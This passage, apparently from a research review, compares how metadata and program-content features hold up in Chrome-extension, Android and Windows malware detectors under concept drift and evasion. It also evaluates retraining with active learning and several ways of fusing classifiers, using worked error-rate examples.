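Two studies by another team come closer to answering this question. In *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection* (2023), Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues tested random forests on 124,000 apps, mostly from 2019 to 2021, using random splits. Program-content features were more accurate than metadata, with opcodes reaching 97.3% and API calls 96.8%, compared with 94.9% for permissions.

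In *ActDroid*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2024) then fed the apps to classifiers in order of release. They also delayed the labels, because apps in their data took an average of 40 days to receive a usable VirusTotal report. Permissions still worked well in this test, but API calls found in the code became one of the worst kinds of feature. The researchers note that almost every Android update adds or removes such calls. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so time order may not be the only reason for the reversal.

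Not all manifest features last as well as permissions. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of the decline of a Drebin-style detector to about 100 features. One group of these consisted mainly of common web addresses, which are program content. Another consisted mainly of activities (an app's screens) and intents (the messages that trigger its actions), many of which come from the manifest. Android defines a fairly short list of permissions, whereas developers can name their own screens and choose their own web addresses. Whether a feature's possible values are fixed or chosen freely by developers may predict how well it lasts better than whether it is metadata or content. API calls are a partial exception, because Android defines them but keeps revising them.

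The Chrome and Android results therefore agree only in part. Metadata beat source code on new Chrome malware, and permissions outlasted API calls on Android. But the Chrome metadata classifier relied on file counts and words from the listings, while the Android classifier used only permissions, so the two succeeded with different features.

### Windows: little evidence by feature family

For Windows, there are many files with known dates but few comparisons between kinds of feature. Alharbi and Syed quote Joyce and colleagues, who suggest that the features in EMBER2024 are "resistant to concept drift due to small temporal changes". That claim is about the whole feature vector, which mixes metadata with content. The new study's plan includes weekly tests of whether the features have shifted, but it has no results yet.

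*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) compared rules learned from six malware families with rules learned from altered versions. Its method detected the change with 92% accuracy. However, an automated attack tool produced the altered versions, so the experiment measures that tool's changes rather than how malware changes over time.

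A 2012 study by Singh and colleagues found negligible drift in pairs of consecutive instructions across three real malware families. Stability within three families is weak evidence that a detector using these pairs would work on new families, and it doesn't show that the pairs distinguish malware from benign software. It therefore remains unclear which kind of feature lasts longest on Windows.

### Retraining on a few chosen examples

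If no feature lasts indefinitely, a store has to retrain its detector, and each new training example needs a label. Active learning reduces the amount of labeling by choosing the examples that should improve the classifier most. Rosenzweig and colleagues tried this on the combined classifier with extensions from 2022. They tested the classifier on one month's extensions, picked the 15 whose scores were closest to the threshold, added them to the training data with correct labels, and retrained before the next month. With 300 trees and a threshold of 8.8%, the chosen extensions would be those that about 26 trees voted "malicious".

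Over the year, this classifier made fewer errors than one that the researchers never updated. Choosing 50 extensions a month was not substantially better than choosing 15. Adding 15 random extensions often made the classifier worse than not updating it. Even with active learning, precision dropped sharply in June 2022, when the new extensions were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers chose 15 using the same year of data, so a different number may work better in another year.

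Eleven updates of 15 extensions need only 165 labels, but those labels are hard to obtain. The experiment used labels that Google's removals had supplied by late 2023, and a store can't wait that long. VirusTotal would be little help, since only 173 of the 7,140 known malicious extensions (2.4%) were flagged by at least two of its engines. The researchers' own reviews took from a few minutes to several hours per extension, and active learning selects the cases the classifier is unsure about.

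The Chrome experiment retrained only the combined classifier, so it doesn't show which features benefit most from retraining. *McNdroid* compares them on Android, using an active-learning method by Chen, Ding and Wagner. The table gives the scores, apparently F1, for 2018–2025.

| Features | 50 labels a month | 400 labels a month |
|---|---|---|
| Static (manifest and code) | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| Call graph | 53.7% | 62.5% |
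| Dynamic | 34.2% | 46.1% |

Using eight times as many labels raised the scores by 9 to 12 points but did not change the ranking. When Kamol and colleagues retrained on all the labelled apps up to 2025, static features averaged 91.4% and call-graph features 89.3%. Much of the call graph's weakness therefore came from old training data. Continuing to train a model on only each new year's apps worked far less well. Static features then averaged 31.8% by 2025, so a detector needs to keep its older examples too.

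Classifiers can be retrained when drift is detected instead of on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared classifiers that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when a separate model detected drift. The last approach was about as accurate as regular retraining and required far fewer new models. However, it depends on a good drift detector. One that uses only feature values could respond to harmless changes, and could miss a change in which of two familiar-looking groups is malicious.

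## Does combining both kinds of feature make a detector more robust?

A detector that uses both metadata and program content should be harder to evade than one that uses either alone, because rewriting a store listing does not change the code, and obfuscating the code does not change the account's age. Rosenzweig and colleagues expect their combined Chrome classifier to catch what the metadata and source-code classifiers each miss, but they did not test it against attackers. Whether they are right depends on the method of combining the two kinds of feature, known as fusion, and on how often both kinds fail on the same program.

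### Four ways to combine the evidence

- With joined features, one classifier receives the metadata and content features together and returns a single score, g(m, c).
- With averaged scores, separate classifiers score the metadata and the content, and the detector compares the average with a threshold.
- The "either" rule flags an upload if at least one of the two classifiers flags it.
- The "both" rule flags an upload only if the two classifiers agree.

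*Cross-Domain Malware Detection via Probability-Level Fusion of Lightweight Gradient Boosting Models* (2025) points out that averaging keeps each classifier's confidence, which voting discards. Averaging can help an attacker, though, because a low score can cancel a high one. Suppose Heron Tab's code scores 80% and its rewritten listing scores 10%. The average is 45%, so a detector with a 50% threshold passes it, but the "either" rule flags it because of the code.

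To see what the two voting rules cost, suppose the metadata classifier misses 50% of malicious uploads and the content classifier misses 80%. The "either" rule misses an upload only when both classifiers do. If their errors are independent, that happens for 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of malicious uploads. In general, if the miss rates are a and b, the share d that both classifiers miss satisfies

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ d ≤ min(a, b),

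so the "either" rule misses between 30% and 50%. The "both" rule misses every upload that at least one classifier misses, a share of a + b − d. That is 90% if the errors are independent, and between 80% and 100% in general.

The "both" rule raises fewer false alarms than the "either" rule. Suppose the metadata classifier flags 2% of benign uploads and the content classifier flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule flags 6.9% of benign uploads and the "both" rule flags 0.1%. If the errors may be dependent, the "either" rule flags between 5% and 7%, and the "both" rule between 0% and 2%. The table applies these rates to 100 malicious and 9,900 benign uploads, assuming independence.

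| Detector | Malicious uploads found | Benign uploads flagged | False alarms among all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata alone | 50 | 198 | 80% |
| Content alone | 20 | 495 | 96% |
| "Either" rule | 60 | 683 | 92% |
| "Both" rule | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Adding the weak content classifier under the "either" rule finds 10 more malicious uploads but also raises 485 more false alarms. A store might reasonably decide this isn't worth it.

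If attackers such as Heron Tab's publisher learn to write listings that always get past the metadata classifier, the "either" rule still catches the 20% that the content classifier finds. The "both" rule catches nothing, because evading one classifier is enough to evade the rule.

### Why a joined model can do worse than one of its parts

A model trained on both kinds of feature learns from past data how much weight to give each feature. If attackers later disguise the features with the most weight, the rest may not have enough weight to trigger an alarm.

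For example, a store's combined detector might give 5 points for a suspicious server address in the code and 3 points for a large number of files, and flag any extension that scores at least 5. Those weights suit training data in which most malware has both features and some benign extensions also have many files. If Heron Tab's publisher encrypts the server address, the extension scores 3 and passes. A metadata classifier that used only the file count might have flagged it, but would also have raised more false alarms.

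Something like this may have happened in the Chrome study, where the combined classifier missed 66% of the withheld 2023 malware and the metadata classifier missed 54%. An "either" rule can't miss anything that the metadata classifier catches. It would have missed at most 170 of the 275 extensions with readable code, while the combined classifier missed 182. But on the original test data it would have flagged between 1.9% and 3.5% of benign extensions, compared with 1.3% for the combined classifier.

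Forged metadata can have the same effect on a model that combines both kinds of feature. When Li, Ma and colleagues forged AgentGuard's quality fields, the full detector performed worse than one that used only package names.

Even without an attacker, combining features does not always help. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) tried to detect encrypted traffic between infected computers and servers running Cobalt Strike, an attack tool. They used two groups of metadata: traffic statistics, such as packet sizes and timing, and details of the handshake that sets up the encrypted connection. Gradient-boosted trees had an F1 score of 0.775 with the traffic statistics, 0.829 with the handshake details and 0.797 with both. For random forests, combining the features raised the best score only from 0.856 to 0.859. Averaging the scores of four separate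 models gave the highest F1 score, 0.878. These differences are small compared with the variation between test sets (a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.18), so the ranking is uncertain, but the study gives little reason to expect a large gain from fusion.

### The Chrome agreement vote

Rosenzweig and colleagues also tried a strict form of the "both" rule, which flagged an extension only if the metadata, source-code and combined classifiers all did. In the laboratory, only 25 of the 1,321 extensions it flagged (1.9%) were false alarms, compared with 11% to 15% for the separate classifiers. But the miss rate rose to 8.15%, from between 4.6% and 6.2%.

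The three votes are not independent, since the combined classifier uses the same features as the other two. The metadata and source-code classifiers share no features, but their errors overlapped. Each flagged slightly under 2% of benign extensions. If those errors had been independent, the two classifiers would have had about 4 false positives in common among the 12,337 benign extensions with readable code, but they had at least 25.

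All three classifiers flagged 1,131 of the newer, unlabelled extensions. The researchers manually reviewed 200 of these and found no clear sign of harm in 148.

Malware was probably rarer among these extensions than in the laboratory data, but that can't explain so many false alarms. At the laboratory rate of 25 in 12,337, the vote would have wrongly flagged about 60 of the 30,004 extensions with readable code, far fewer than the 148 false alarms in the reviewed sample alone. Requiring two classifiers to agree evidently gives little protection against concept drift when both were trained on the same outdated data.

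The vote was still useful for choosing what to review. The 40 malicious extensions had about 11 million users. Twenty-two of the extensions sent users' IP addresses, operating systems and a generated identifier to outside servers, and six stole login details for popular websites. By September 2025, 17 of the 40 had left the store and another 17 had received updates.

### Android features under obfuscation

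The clearest evidence that fusion can help comes from Molina-Coronado and colleagues, who combined the Android feature families that had been accurate on ordinary apps and steady under obfuscation. A strict cut-off left only API functions, while looser cut-offs added permissions and strings, then components and opcodes. They trained a random forest on each combination, using only unobfuscated apps. Accuracy is again weighted equally between malware and benign apps.

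| Feature families | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, obfuscated | Malware detected, obfuscated | Benign apps flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API functions | 0.923 | 0.898 | 85.8% | 6.0% |
| API functions, permissions, strings | 0.927 | 0.922 | 88.9% | 4.4% |
| All of these, components, opcodes | 0.927 | 0.916 | 88.9% | 5.6% |

Adding permissions and strings removed most of the loss from obfuscation. Reflection, which hides API calls, did not change the string model's decisions, and encryption, which hides strings, did not change the API model's decisions. Each test applied only one obfuscation strategy, so at least one informative kind of feature always remained intact. An attacker who used reflection and encryption together might cause a much larger loss.

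Components and opcodes added nothing to this. The opcode model had flagged 25% of benign apps even without obfuscation, and junk code changed most of its decisions. Components were steadier, but they come from the same manifest as permissions and were less accurate on their own, so they probably repeated evidence the detector already had. According to the paper's discussion, the largest combination also detected less malware than the middle one, but the results table gives both the same detection rate. By the table's figures, the two differ only in false alarms.

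The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from metadata, because the researchers did not test API functions combined with only permissions or only strings. They also chose which feature families to combine using results on the same apps they later used for testing, which may slightly inflate the best combination's result. If 1% of apps were malicious, about 83% of that combination's alarms on obfuscated apps would still be false.

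### Spreading the weight

If a combined model fails because it relies on a few features, one remedy is to make it rely on more of them. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied this idea to Drebin, which adds up the weights of the features an app has. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the method as setting a lower and an upper limit on every weight during training.

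If no weight can exceed k in size, changing one yes/no feature lowers the score by at most k. An app that is s points above the threshold therefore needs at least s/k changes to evade detection. For an app 6 points above the threshold, two changes could be enough if some weights are as large as 3, but at least 12 are needed if the limit is 0.5. In the 2017 experiments, evading the evenly weighted detector took about ten times as many changes as evading the original. However, the evenly weighted detector is less accurate on unaltered apps, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attributes partly to the defence and partly to minor problems in training its own version.

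The number of changes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when several features change together. The Chrome classifiers have 400 features for words in the description. Limiting each word's weight does not limit the description's total weight, and a publisher can rewrite the whole description in a few minutes. To protect a detector that combines metadata with content, the limit would have to apply to groups of features that an attacker can change together.

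### Training with a modality missing

Another defence is to design the detector to work when one of its sources is missing or corrupted. *RobustA* (2025) reviews evidence that models using several sources degrade sharply in these conditions, and proposes a detector designed for them, though it detects unusual events rather than malware.

*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a Windows malware model works when some of its sources are missing. The model combines four forms of each program: its disassembled instructions, a graph of its function calls, and its raw bytes turned into an image and into sound. All four are program content, so the results are about combining sources in general, not about metadata. Disassembly often fails, so many training files had no instructions or no call graph, and the model received an empty input for whatever was missing. The table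 shows the model's accuracy when the researchers removed sources during testing.

| Sources removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Any one | 94.2% to 97.9% |
| Instructions and call graph | 93.1% |
| Image and sound | 92.4% |
| Image and instructions | 82.4% |
| Image and call graph | 78.9% |

The model still performs well without one source but sometimes performs badly without two. In the last row, the instructions and the sound are still available. Classifiers trained on only one of these were 93.7% and 92.9% accurate, although the researchers tested them only on files that had all four forms. The joined model had apparently learned to use some sources only in combination with others. Training with missing inputs doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the image and the sound were never missing in training and removing both caused a drop of only 5.9 percentage points.

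A missing source can also correlate with the label. According to the study's counts, about 96% of the programs with a call graph but no instructions were malicious, while about 82% of those with instructions but no call graph were benign. A model can learn these associations, as other classifiers learned to recognise packing, but they may not hold in other datasets.

When Howard and colleagues tested the model on 18,872 files from another collection, its accuracy was 68.2%. Two-thirds of those files were malicious, so flagging every file would have been 66.7% accurate. The model detected 88.2% of the malware, but these figures imply that it also flagged about 72% of the benign files. The call-graph part alone was more accurate, at 71.6%.

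Karbab (2026), in *One Space, Two Views*, had more success when one source was nearly empty. The study used 36,276 Android apps, each with a list of the API functions in its code and a sandbox report of its behaviour. A language model converts both texts into lists of numbers, and training moves these lists closer together if they come from the same app or from apps with the same label. When one source was almost empty, the AUC of the fused detector fell by no more than 0.005. With the same language model but without this training, it fell by 0.06. Karbab tested sources that were naturally sparse or randomly damaged, but left attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

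### Defending against one altered source

An altered source can do more harm than a missing one because it supplies false evidence. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured this on tasks outside malware. In one task, a model had to name the action in a kitchen video from its images, motion and sound. The attacker could make small changes to any one of these sources, chosen to do the most damage. The table gives the share of actions for which each model named the correct verb.

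| Fusion method | No attack | One source altered |
|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 59.0% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Averaged scores | 56.8% | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 61.5% | 46.5% to 48.5% |
| Only the two unaltered sources | – | 50.0% to 55.8% |

Having two sound sources out of three gave the ordinary models almost no protection. Odd-one-out fusion recovered most of the loss by looking for the source that doesn't fit the others. With k sources, the model prepares k + 1 combinations: one that leaves out each source in turn and one that uses them all. A second network estimates the probability oᵢ that source i is the altered one, or that none is, and the model computes

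z = Σᵢ oᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is the combination that leaves out source i, and the last term uses every source. The researchers trained both networks against attacks designed for the complete system, and they tested it against attackers who knew how it worked.

The method needs at least three sources, because with only a listing and a program, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which of the two is misleading. Malware detection can partly avoid this problem because the attacker always wants to look benign. A store can act on whichever source looks more suspicious, as the "either" rule does, without working out which one the attacker altered.

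Comparing sources also works best when they contain much of the same information. The network correctly identified which source had been altered, or that none had, more than 93% of the time with three overlapping views of a road, but only 67% to 89% with the kitchen videos. A store listing and a program's code probably overlap less than the sources in either test. The attacks made small changes to images and sound, whereas a publisher can replace a whole description.

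### Checking whether the program fits its description

A detector that compares metadata with content can find evidence that neither contains alone. Heron Tab and Otter Log both send browsing addresses to a server, but Heron Tab's listing offers photographs, while Otter Log's offers to back up the user's history. The three-feature detector could not tell them apart. The store could add a feature r(m, c) that equals 1 when the code handles sensitive data in a way that the listing doesn't mention. This feature would be 1 for Heron Tab and 0 for Otter Log.

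Heron Tab's publisher could respond by advertising a history backup, which would set r to 0. But people looking for wallpaper might not install an extension advertised that way, so this forgery could lose the publisher more installs than an ordinary change of wording would.

The Chrome metadata classifier has a simple version of this check. For each permission an extension requests, it counts how many of the four similar extensions recommended by Google do not request it, so a permission that is unusual for that kind of product stands out. Rosenzweig and colleagues don't report how well these features work alone, and none was among the combined classifier's five most important features in any year.

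In a related test, Karbab checked whether a sandbox report came from a given app. The detector separated true report-app pairs from random ones with an AUC of 0.983, but the AUC fell to 0.885 when the wrong app belonged to the same malware family, so large mismatches are easier to find than small ones. The test did not cover what apps advertise to users, so it is only indirect evidence that a store could check descriptions this way.

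### When both modalities fail together

Yang and colleagues assume that several sources rarely fail at once, particularly when they come from separate physical sensors. This assumption is reasonable for a car's cameras but less so for an extension, because one publisher writes both the listing and the code and can change them in the same upload.

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues simulated an attacker who disguises both the handshake and the timing and volume of the traffic, by replacing those features with values from benign connections. Every model then had a lower F1 score than a detector that flags everything, which scores 0.711 on their data. The simulation probably overstates the danger, since it assumes perfect imitation and may create combinations of values that no real connection could have. An attacker can change the handshake in minutes, but disguising the timing and volume makes the connection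 slower and less stable.

Errors can overlap without any deliberate attack. One measure of this is the Q statistic,

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁),

where N₁₁ counts the items that both models classify correctly, N₀₀ those that both get wrong, and the other two those that only one gets right. Independent errors give a Q of 0, and the maximum is 1. For the two strongest traffic models, Q was 0.983. Depending on the pair of models, both were wrong on 14% to 17% of connections, and no vote between them could correct those errors.

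Two kinds of feature can be missing for the same programs when extracting them depends on the same tool. In the Windows collection that Howard and colleagues used, the instructions were missing for 16% of programs and the call graph for 21%. If these failures had been independent, both would have been missing for about 3.4% of programs. The actual figure was 7.6%, because the instructions and the call graph depend on the same disassembly software.

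Metadata and content features can also fail for the same reason. The move to Manifest V3 changed extensions' manifests and code at the same time. An attacker who buys a trusted extension and keeps the harmful code on a remote server inherits its good record and leaves little to find in the uploaded code.

Even a small shared weakness can greatly reduce the benefit of combining classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of malware, and a detector flags a file if either classifier does. If their errors were independent, the detector would miss 0.25% of malware. If 2% of malware evades both for the same reason, it misses at least 2%, which is at least eight times as much. Adding a third classifier with the same weakness would not reduce that 2%.
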